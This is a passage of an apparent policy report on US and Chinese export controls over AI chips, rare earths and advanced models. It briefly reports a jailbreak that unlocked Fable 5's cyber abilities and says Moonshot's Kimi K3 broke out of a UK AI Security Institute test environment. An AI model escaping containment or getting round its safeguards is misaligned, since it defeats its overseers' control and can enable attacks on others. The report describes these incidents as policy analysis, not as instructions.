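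The researchers claim only an association between the controls and China's turn to open models. They also note that the Chinese government was already promoting open-source software in its 2021 five-year plan, before the controls, so the controls could have strengthened that policy without causing it. These objections apply less to the study's evidence about use across borders. American developers and company researchers worked with Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, although American patents hardly mentioned them. If the controls did encourage China to publish its models, they also gave Americans more Chinese technology to build on.

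### Beijing's answer to the controls

Chinese leaders had wanted domestic chips long before 2022, and the controls gave them a better argument for the expense. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, soon after Washington stopped sales of the H20, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI and for work on advanced chips and basic software. Chinese companies had often preferred Nvidia's products because they were better and came with familiar software. Weaker Chinese chips became a more reasonable purchase once Washington could cut off Nvidia's supply without warning.

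When Washington relaxed the controls, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from taking full advantage. In July 2025, within weeks of the US decision to allow H20 sales again, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that it had a backdoor. In November, Reuters reported that officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. After Trump approved the H200, his adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" it, according to a note in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told customs agents not to admit H200s. About two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand. Beijing was apparently trying to protect demand for Huawei's chips while letting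 its largest companies buy the Nvidia chips they could not yet replace.

China also threatened to retaliate. In May 2025 its Ministry of Commerce warned that anyone who helped enforce the American guidance on Ascend chips might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. Companies that operated in both countries could face penalties for obeying either country's rules. Meanwhile, China was building up its own export controls, especially on minerals.

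The chip controls achieved little as coercion, partly because Washington never said which AI policy it wanted from China in exchange for chips. They were intended to limit what China could do, regardless of what it decided, and had some success at that. They also affected China's policies on domestic chips and purchases from Nvidia, but mostly in the direction Washington wanted to avoid.

### Bargaining power and trust

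Supporters of the controls can argue that they give Washington leverage. Chinese developers want more compute than they can get at home, so the United States could trade access to chips for limits on dangerous AI development. There is some evidence that chips can be traded for concessions. When sales of the H20 resumed in July 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a "negotiating chip" in talks with China, and Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. If the magnets were part of the exchange, the United States got something for relaxing a control, though it had nothing to do with AI safety. In the case of the H200, the United States gave up a much larger restriction and asked for a share of Nvidia's revenue.

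This bargaining power will not last indefinitely. Every Ascend chip Huawei makes reduces the value of an American offer, and Beijing reduces it further when it tells companies not to buy American chips. Its reluctance could partly be a negotiating position, since it still approved some purchases. But the controls are a poor basis for trading chips for limits on AI if China doubts that the chips will keep coming. It has good reason for doubt, because between April and August 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again and then demanded a share of the revenue.

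Some argue from the same record that controls destroy trust. The United States issued its guidance on Huawei's chips a day after the two governments announced a trade truce in Geneva, and Beijing complained that the guidance undermined the agreement. The broader American aim of delaying Chinese AI also gives China a reason to suspect American proposals for mutual restraint. China already has less compute, so a limit on training large models would look very much like the chip controls, even if the people proposing it were sincerely worried about safety.

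Despite their mistrust over chips, the two governments agreed on an incident channel for AI in September 2026, while most of the controls were in force. But such a channel requires each side to give up very little, while a limit on development would require China to give up something valuable, relying on an American promise. Chip controls would help to obtain such a limit only if Washington offered to relax them in return and could convince Beijing that it would honour the offer. By early December 2026 Washington had made no such offer publicly, and its most recent step had been to extend the controls to data centres around the world.

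## How China's export controls came to resemble America's

For years Chinese officials objected to the way American export law reaches companies in other countries. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) claimed much the same power. It announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products containing Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. American chip controls helped provoke the announcement, but they don't explain its form, which MOFCOM most likely took from American law. The evidence of copying is better here than for AI strategies or safety institutes.

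### The two systems side by side

China long controlled exports through separate regulations on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology. In October 2020 the Standing Committee of China's parliament, the National People's Congress (NPC), passed an Export Control Law to bring them into one system (NPC Standing Committee, 2020). A State Council regulation on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, added the details and took effect on 1 December 2024.

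| American measure | Chinese counterpart | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (1997; Huawei added May 2019) | Unreliable Entity List (announced May 2019, rules issued September 2020) | Similar name, different effect |
| Unverified List (2002) | Watch list (December 2024) | Close |
| Export Control Reform Act (August 2018) | Export Control Law (October 2020) | General; Chinese drafting began in 2016 |
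| Rules on foreign-made goods (decades old; extended against Huawei in 2020) | Article 49 of the dual-use regulation (December 2024), first detailed in MOFCOM's Announcement 61 (9 October 2025) | Very close |
| Licence requirement for Americans who support advanced chipmaking in China (October 2022) | Licence requirement for Chinese citizens who support foreign rare-earth production, in Announcement 62 (9 October 2025) | Close |
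| 50 percent ownership rule (29 September 2025) | 50 percent clause in Announcement 61 (9 October 2025) | Very close |

A supplier needs a licence to send American goods to a company on the US Entity List. In *Reflections on the Extraterritorial Application of Export Control Law*, the Chinese legal scholar Ma Mingjun (2024) counted more than 800 Chinese names on that list. Two weeks after Washington added Huawei to it, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announced the Unreliable Entity List, which it uses to bar foreign companies from trading with China or investing there. In October 2025 MOFCOM listed TechInsights, a Canadian firm. According to Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths*, TechInsights had taken apart one of Huawei's AI chips and found components from TSMC.

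China keeps a control list and a watch list of foreign buyers. The control list, which is closer to the American Entity List, covers buyers who break the conditions of a sale or threaten national security. The watch list covers buyers who refuse to cooperate when officials check how they use Chinese goods. Exporters who sell to buyers on the watch list lose access to simplified licensing. The American Unverified List works in nearly the same way.

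The two statutes are weaker evidence of borrowing. According to Steptoe's *China's first export control statute may be around the corner*, MOFCOM began drafting the Chinese law in 2016 and published its first draft on 16 June 2017, more than a year before Congress passed the American act. If the Chinese drafters followed an American model, they used the older export regulations, which the act later put on a new legal footing.

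### How American rules reach foreign-made goods

Under the American minimum-content rule, or *de minimis* rule, a product made abroad falls under American law if controlled American parts or software exceed a set share of its value. The share is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned ones, though for some sensitive items any American content counts. If a factory in Malaysia builds a $1,000 server with $300 of controlled American chips, the American share is 30 percent, so the factory needs an American licence wherever an exporter in California would need one. Ma gives the example of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that the Commerce Department punished for selling equipment containing American chips and software to countries such as Iran.

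The foreign direct product rule covers goods based on how they are made. A chip with no American parts can still fall under American law if its maker used specified American technology or software, or made it in a plant whose main equipment is a product of such technology. Nearly all advanced chip factories depend on American software or machinery, so when the Commerce Department extended the rule against Huawei in May and August 2020, it could stop TSMC from making Huawei's processors in Taiwan. Ma points out that after the August change the rule could cover a sale between two other companies, even if Huawei never received the goods.

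### What MOFCOM announced in October 2025

MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), generally known as Announcement 61, combined both devices. It covered certain magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets (blocks of material from which chipmakers deposit thin films). A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export these goods from one foreign country to another if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. The usual American threshold is 250 times as high.

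No value threshold applied to products made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling. A European magnet factory that used Australian ore and a Chinese production process would have needed a licence even if its magnets contained no Chinese material. MOFCOM also required foreign companies to get a licence before re-exporting listed items made in China.

Suppose a Japanese company sells a small motor to a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines for $2,000. The motor's magnets, also made in Japan, contain $3 worth of Chinese dysprosium, which keeps them magnetic at high temperatures.

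Chinese share = $3 ÷ $2,000 = 0.15 percent

From 1 December 2025, a Japanese company would have needed permission from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) to ship a $2,000 motor to the Netherlands if the motor contained a listed type of magnet and Chinese content made up more than 0.1 percent of its value. The American 25 percent rule would apply to the same motor only if it contained more than $500 worth of controlled American content.

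MOFCOM would then have considered the buyer and the use. It would have decided case by case if the Dutch company's machines were for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, and it would have done the same for research on AI "with potential military uses". It would in principle have refused a licence for a foreign military user, a buyer on the control list or watch list, or a subsidiary at least 50 percent owned by a company on either list.

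If the Dutch company put the motor into a $10 million machine that contained no other Chinese rare earths, the rare earths would make up 0.00003 percent of the machine's value, and the value rule would not apply. The rule would probably have disrupted trade in components and spare parts more than in finished machines. That could still have been serious for a company such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking equipment, which buys parts from many countries. Geopolitechs cites a source who said that ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying allied governments for help.

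### Suspended, but not withdrawn

MOFCOM never enforced the rules on foreign-made goods. They were due to start on 1 December 2025, but Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in late October, and in November China suspended its October measures for a year. Only the requirement for items made in China had taken effect. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reported that on 9 November 2026, a day before the pause was due to end, MOFCOM extended it to 10 January 2027. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, lists 11 January 2027 as the new start date for Announcement 61.

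Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters in China still needed licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, under separate rules from April 2025. The Japanese company in the example could ship its motor freely in December 2026, but its magnet supplier still depended on MOFCOM to license the dysprosium.

China had also banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. China later suspended the ban, and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 but kept the ban on exports to American military users.

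The short extensions followed the trade truce, which also runs until 10 January. In late November the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China, and MOFCOM reserved the right to respond. Xi was expected to meet Trump again in Miami in December. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher who called the pause on the metals ban a sign of goodwill. But suspending the controls for two months at a time also lets Beijing keep threatening to restore them.

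### Controls on AI technology, companies and staff

Beijing's controls on AI itself owe less to American export law. On 28 August 2020, three weeks after Trump moved to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Chinese ministries added personalised recommendation technology to their catalogue of restricted exports. ByteDance now needed Beijing's approval for any sale that included TikTok's recommendation algorithm, one of its most valuable assets. The timing suggests that Beijing was responding to Trump, but the catalogue had existed for years under China's Foreign Trade Law, so the ministries did not need to copy an American rule.

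Beijing reversed Meta's purchase of Manus after the sale had gone through. Manus makes an AI agent for tasks such as market research and coding. Its founders started the business in China and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta bought it for more than $2 billion in late December 2025. Small (2026) reports in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* that Chinese officials investigated whether the sale had broken laws on export controls and technology transfer.

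On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited "foreign investment" in the AI startup Manus and ordered the parties to cancel Meta's $2 billion acquisition of it. Meta had already built some of Manus's technology into its products (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and warned that some users might lose data (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

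Although the investigation had covered export controls, the commission's order rested on foreign investment rules. Its closest American precedent is therefore Trump's August 2020 order for ByteDance to undo its 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, the app it had merged into TikTok, rather than an export rule. Both governments used their power to order the reversal of a completed deal and keep technology or data away from the rival, but there is no evidence that Chinese officials consulted the American order.

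According to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, the commission had authority because teams in Beijing and Wuhan had developed the product. The article also cites a report that Beijing now requires approval for American investment in leading AI companies, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance. The United States already restricts American investment in Chinese AI, so investors may now face barriers from both governments on the same transaction.

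Travel restrictions are harder to document. The Decoder reports that Chinese authorities stopped two Manus co-founders from leaving the country in March 2026, during the investigation. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. These reports describe official advice, company practice and action against two individuals, not a published rule for everyone who works on AI.

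Export law can also restrict what AI staff share with foreign colleagues, even within the same country. Under the American "deemed export" rule, showing controlled source code to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export. China's law likewise covers Chinese citizens and organisations that provide controlled items to foreigners. USCBC, an association of American companies trading with China, complained in its *Feedback on the Draft Export Control Law* (2020) that the draft left this concept unclear and could cause serious problems for multinational research teams.

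### Whether China modelled its rules on American law

Chinese officials have acknowledged learning from other countries' export controls without naming the United States. In its 2017 drafting note, MOFCOM said it had drawn on mature practice and advanced experience at home and abroad. When the dual-use regulation came out in 2024, officials said they had created the watch list with reference to "international experience and practice", according to a translation by CISTEC (2024), a Japanese centre that advises companies on security-related trade controls. They had a diplomatic reason to be vague, because China's State Council Information Office (2021) had published a white paper opposing the abuse of export controls, and China often accuses Washington of such abuse.

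Outside observers have been more direct. CISTEC describes the 2024 regulation as introducing re-export controls similar to American ones, including both mechanisms for foreign-made goods. Geopolitechs matches the three categories in Announcement 61 to paragraphs of the US export regulations and says the Chinese rule on foreign-made goods "draws inspiration" from the American one.

Ma's evidence is especially useful because he was criticising the American rules, not praising China for learning from them. In 2024, shortly before the State Council issued the dual-use regulation, he called the minimum-content and foreign direct product rules peculiar to American law. Japan, South Korea, Britain and the European Union had adopted some elements of American extraterritorial control, but Ma found these two rules mainly in the United States. He argued that international law does not let a state control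 a product abroad merely because of where its parts or technology came from. He warned that if every country claimed such a power, a company might need licences from several governments for one sale.

The American rules on foreign-made goods preceded the Chinese ones by decades. European governments were already protesting such rules in 1982, when Washington tried to stop foreign companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The American 50 percent rule preceded the Chinese one by only ten days. MOFCOM had probably prepared much of Announcement 61 before Washington issued its rule, but it could have added the ownership clause in those ten days.

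American export law could plausibly have influenced China's through Chinese lawyers and scholars, who had studied it closely because their clients and the country's leading companies had to deal with it. *When Deals Meet Controls (1)* (Li, Zi and Ni, 2024), a guide from a Chinese law firm, explained to investors which items fell under the American regulations. Such publications show that the knowledge was available in China, though not that MOFCOM's drafters used them.

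Besides the two devices and the 50 percent clause, Announcement 61 singled out logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, close to the American limit. MOFCOM departed from the American rules on memory chips, setting its threshold at 256 layers, twice the American figure. China's method of enforcement also looked similar. The US Commerce Department sometimes writes to individual companies to tell them that they need a licence. Geopolitechs cites South Korean reports that in 2025 Chinese officials wrote to South Korean manufacturers, demanding that they stop supplying American military contractors with equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths.

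International practice better explains some other parts of the Chinese system. China's unified control list, issued in November 2024, has ten industry categories and five types of item, the same structure as both the American and European Union lists. ChemRadar's *MOFCOM answers questions on the dual-use export control list* (2024) reproduces an official statement that the drafters drew on mature international practice, which is probably accurate for the list. It explains the rules on foreign-made goods less convincingly, because few other countries had similar rules.

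### Copying the form and answering the rival

Where China found the legal form for a control does not explain why it used one. MOFCOM said it had acted because foreign organisations were passing Chinese rare earths to military users. But it had condemned the American 50 percent rule about an hour after the rule's release and promised to protect Chinese companies. The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin explicitly linked the October measures to that rule. Beijing could also retaliate without copying export law, and in the same week as the October measures it opened an antitrust investigation of the American chip company Qualcomm.

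The history of the Export Control Law also suggests two separate influences. The Ministry of Commerce's 2017 draft included a principle of reciprocity. The drafters had removed it by December 2019, and the US-China Business Council welcomed the change. After the United States tightened its rules against Huawei in 2020, the final law allowed China to take reciprocal measures against countries that abused export controls. The drafters were already borrowing foreign practice in 2017, but the American campaign against Huawei may explain why they restored reciprocity.

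Learning is the most plausible explanation for China's rules on foreign-made goods. Chinese officials had seen the United States use such a rule to cut Huawei off from factories in Taiwan, so they had evidence that it could work. Emulation fits less well because Beijing regarded the American rules as illegitimate and gained little prestige by adopting them. MOFCOM used its rules in October 2025 to retaliate, but learning better explains why it had them ready.

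Ma also discusses countermeasures as a possible legal defence. These are otherwise unlawful acts that international law allows a state to use, proportionately, to make another state stop its own violation. But a state may direct them only against the state responsible, and Announcement 61 would have required licences from Japanese and European companies as well. In April 2026 the State Council nevertheless issued a regulation against "improper" foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction. CISTEC (2026) notes that the regulation also asserts China's right to exercise jurisdiction abroad in response, and warns that Japanese companies could face conflicting American and Chinese rules.

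## Restrictions on foreign access to advanced models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Less than four weeks later, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign use of China's best models. The officials had had almost no time to see what the American order achieved, and the United States had already withdrawn it by the time the report appeared. If the order influenced them, they probably took it as a signal that it is acceptable for a government to keep its strongest models at home. That would be cue-following, and no other episode between the two countries comes closer to a test of it.

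The United States and China had already been restricting models by nationality since soon after ChatGPT appeared, with each country blocking the other's models or limiting foreign access to its own.

### Barriers before 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic restricted Chinese access to their models before the American government did, and they went further than any law required. OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in China, but many Chinese developers reached its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. In June 2024 OpenAI told them it would start blocking this traffic on 9 July. Chinese competitors, including Zhipu and Baidu, offered OpenAI's customers free credits to switch. Anthropic also kept its Claude models out of China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world that are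 more than half Chinese-owned. It said such companies might have to help Chinese intelligence services and could use distillation to build competing models.

China's internet filters also block American chatbots, and a foreign developer would have to register and pass the tests on political content before offering one to the public there. In February 2023, Nikkei reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. These restrictions are older than the American companies' bans and come from the censorship that China had long applied to search engines and social media.

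American officials restricted DeepSeek mainly because they worried about what would happen to users' data in China. Texas barred the company's app from state devices on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the release of R1, and New York and Virginia followed in February. In March, Reuters reported that bureaus of the Commerce Department had told staff not to use it on government equipment. The officials did not need a Chinese precedent because American governments had already banned TikTok on their devices. Private companies could still use the app or download DeepSeek's weights.

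The short-lived AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the United States' first attempt to control who abroad could have an American model. In most cases, a developer would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models. People abroad could still have used closed models over the internet, because the weights would have stayed on the developer's computers.

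### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block the hacking abilities for which Mythos was known. Three days later, and ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick told him that Anthropic would need a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement also covered deemed exports, so it applied to foreign engineers in Anthropic's American offices.

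Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company without public consultation. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* sets out his two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

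According to Mondaq, the department was claiming for the first time that a model itself was a controlled item and that giving someone access to a model was an export. Under the 2025 rule, an export would have taken place when a copy of the weights left the country, whereas under Lutnick's letter it took place when, for example, someone in London asked Fable 5 a question. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls are poorly suited to services that provide access to a model, because legislators designed the controls for goods, software and technical information that cross borders.

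Lutnick gave no reason for the order. Reddie reports that an Amazon researcher had found a "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Mondaq cites press reports that the method gave access to the model's full cyber abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), however, describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence to contradict its account.

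The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening but kept its other models available. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off American customers, including any who were using the models to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but conceded several points that might support such an order. It said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible at present, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of a model's cyber abilities. It also agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. But it objected that one narrow jailbreak did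 not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying that standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let a small group of selected organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. He said nothing about Fable 5, the public version, which remained blocked, so the more dangerous model returned first. By 6 July the Commerce Department had withdrawn its restrictions on both models, so the controls lasted less than a month.

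### Beijing's talks with developers and the October draft

Reuters reported on 8 July, citing unnamed sources, that MOFCOM had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Officials were considering several tiers of restrictions. Developers of some models would only have to file paperwork, while the most sensitive models could be used only in China. ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), a summary of the report, adds that the limits could cover both open and closed models, might apply only to future ones, and might never take effect. Officials were also considering making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offence.

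On 16 October, in Announcement 48, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology formally proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI technologies whose export would be banned and 17 that would need a licence. The six include software that uses AI to write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of data under Chinese law.

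For general-purpose models, a licence requirement would apply to the weights, the source code, the design and the methods of training. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would fall under the rule if it met any one of three tests:

1. Its developer trained it with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations, on overall performance or on a narrower measure such as safety or the number of requests it handles.

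The first two tests can give very different results. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. Many Chinese developers save compute with a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on any given token. One of Alibaba's Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion at a time. Suppose Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens:

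6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

That is about a sixth of the compute threshold, but the model easily passes the parameter test. If it used all its parameters for every token, the same training would take about 4.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than four times the threshold. ChinaTalk found that as of October no released Chinese model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations by Epoch AI's estimates, while four had more than 2 trillion parameters.

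MOFCOM said in its published answers to reporters (2026) that its proposed controls did not cover foreigners' access to models, even restricted ones, through APIs, websites and apps. The controls applied when restricted technology moved from China to another country. An Indian bank could therefore send questions to a restricted Qwen model on Alibaba's servers without a Chinese licence. Alibaba would automatically get a licence to move the model to its own data centre in Singapore, but would need an ordinary licence to install it on the bank's computers. If Alibaba had already published the weights, the bank could download them freely.

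| | American model-weight control (January 2025) | Order to Anthropic (June 2026) | Chinese draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Models that meet any of three tests, or were trained on sensitive data |
| Online use from abroad | Free | Licence needed | Free |
| Sending weights to a foreign customer | Licence needed in most cases | Licence needed | Licence needed |
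| Publishing weights | Free | Did not arise, as both models were closed | Automatic licence |
| Position in early December 2026 | Abandoned in May 2025, since repealed | Withdrawn by 6 July | Still a proposal, apart from registration |

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Until the new catalogue is final, exporters of any of the 40 technologies must register the transaction with MOFCOM beforehand. This covers selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad and letting a foreign owner take control of it. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks MOFCOM wanted better data before deciding what to license. On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, both for publishing models and for licensing them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear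 China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual".

The public consultation closed on 15 November, and MOFCOM had not issued a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still described the changes as proposed. The exemptions were also provisional, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned companies not to rely on automatic licences until the final rules confirmed them.

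### Whether Beijing took its cue from Washington

The July report is the only evidence of what officials discussed with the companies, and it is weak evidence because its sources are unnamed. But the October draft supports part of it. As the sources had said, MOFCOM led the work, and the controls covered open as well as closed models. The draft also kept a system of tiers, but changed them to automatic licences, ordinary licences and bans. The sources may have been wrong about a tier for domestic use only, or MOFCOM may have dropped the idea after hearing from the companies. It said in October that it had consulted the main ones.

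The timing is consistent with American influence, since Lutnick's letter came 26 days before the Reuters report and four months before the draft. But the talks that Reuters described could have started before 12 June, and China had been trying to keep AI technology at home for much longer. Recommendation algorithms had been in the same export catalogue since 2020, and Beijing had undone the Manus sale in April 2026. ChinaTalk attributes the rule on foreign owners directly to the Manus case, since a similar sale would need an export licence under the draft.

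Chinese trade officials certainly knew about the American order. The South China Morning Post covered it in Hong Kong the next day, in Chow (2026), *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. On 22 June a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre listed the order among recent trade measures, and the 6 July issue listed its withdrawal. MOFCOM was almost certainly at least as well informed as Shenzhen, but that does not prove that anyone there used the order as a model. In October the ministry said that its proposal, which covered gene therapy and solar cells as well as AI, followed "international practice", and that all major economies had export controls in these fields. It did not mention the United States or Anthropic. Officials had used a similar phrase to explain the watch list in 2024.

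The July plan resembles Lutnick's letter more closely than the October draft does. As Reuters described it, the plan shared the letter's distinctive idea that a government could stop foreigners from using a commercial model at all. Mondaq calls the American action unprecedented, so if Chinese officials did get the idea from abroad, they probably got it from Washington. The October draft has little in common with the letter. MOFCOM left online use unrestricted, whereas Lutnick had blocked it, and proposed general rules instead of an order to one company.

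The draft is much closer to the model-weight control of January 2025. Both apply to the transfer of weights but not to online access, and both use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53 use the same number, while the European Union's AI law uses a tenth of it. No Chinese model had reached the threshold when MOFCOM published the draft, so it added nothing to the other two tests. If MOFCOM had looked only at Chinese models, it would probably have chosen a lower figure. It very likely took the number from American rules, directly or through the many Chinese writings about them, which would mean it drew on a policy that Washington had dropped seventeen months earlier.

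The American and Chinese restrictions also have a plausible common cause. By 2026 models could find and exploit software flaws, which gave any government with advanced developers a reason to worry about who used them. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. MOFCOM cited attacks on infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems as its reason for controlling the most dangerous tools. This concern explains the ban on malicious code well enough without any American example.

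This motive does not explain the whole draft, since a model can rank in the world's top ten without being useful to a hacker. ChinaTalk attributes the rules on frontier models more to protecting China's intellectual property. A commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01 (2026) offers bargaining power as a third motive. It argues that Washington controls the hardware at the start of the supply chain, and that Beijing is now gaining equivalent power in fields where China leads. The inclusion of solar technology supports both the intellectual property and bargaining explanations, because China dominates that industry and Lutnick's letter did not concern it.

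Cue-following plausibly explains the summer talks, when officials may have seen the American order as permission to consider something similar. A dated record of those meetings, or a participant who remembered officials citing Anthropic's case, would largely settle whether they did. Cue-following is a poor explanation for what came next, because a government merely following a cue would not have gone to so much trouble. MOFCOM took three more months, consulted companies, began collecting data on exports and left out the restriction that Washington had imposed.

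### What open weights mean for Chinese policy

Anthropic could obey Lutnick within hours because both models ran on computers it controlled or could shut off. Users received answers from the models but never had the weights. The company could refuse requests and later accept them again, and it could also watch for misuse and block accounts. DeepSeek can do the same with its own online service, but not with weights it has published. If the Chinese government ordered DeepSeek to withdraw a model, the company could take down its own copy, but everyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using and sharing them.

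A government that wants to restrict an open-weight model therefore has to act before publication. The October draft reflects this by exempting technology that is already public and giving MOFCOM a say over new releases. The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish early, and ChinaTalk notes that companies with models above the thresholds could rush to release them before the rules become final.

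Beijing has good reasons not to use this power much. Published weights have helped Chinese companies win foreign users who might otherwise not trust them, because a foreign company can run the model on its own computers and keep its data away from China. This partly addresses the worry behind the American bans on the DeepSeek app. The June order also showed foreign customers the risk of relying on an American service. A company in Europe that had built its products on Fable 5 lost access in an evening through no fault of its own, which could not have happened in the same way with a downloaded Qwen model.

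If MOFCOM refused licences for new weights, Chinese developers could still sell access over the internet, but their service would be much like that of their American competitors, with the added problem that the data would often go to China. Shivam's (2026) *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* describes uncertainty among Indian businesses about future releases. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* says the government still supports open source, and the promise of automatic licences is consistent with that. But even developers who receive licences automatically would depend on a policy that officials can tighten.

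Some developers became more cautious during the consultation. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The proposed ban on exporting cyberattack tools gave all three a reason for caution, but Alibaba had kept some of its largest models closed before, and withholding the weights also helps it charge for access. American developers had been limiting their most capable cyber models for months, so the Chinese companies could have been responding to their competitors as much as to their government.

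## Whether China would slow down if the United States did

An American slowdown could slow Chinese AI development in two ways. The Chinese government might choose to follow, because it shared American concerns or took the American decision as a cue. Or Chinese progress might slow even if the government did not choose to follow, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models and discoveries to learn from. The second would not be policy diffusion, since no Chinese policy would have to change, but it matters just as much to an American government weighing what it would lose by slowing down.

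### The proposals of 2026

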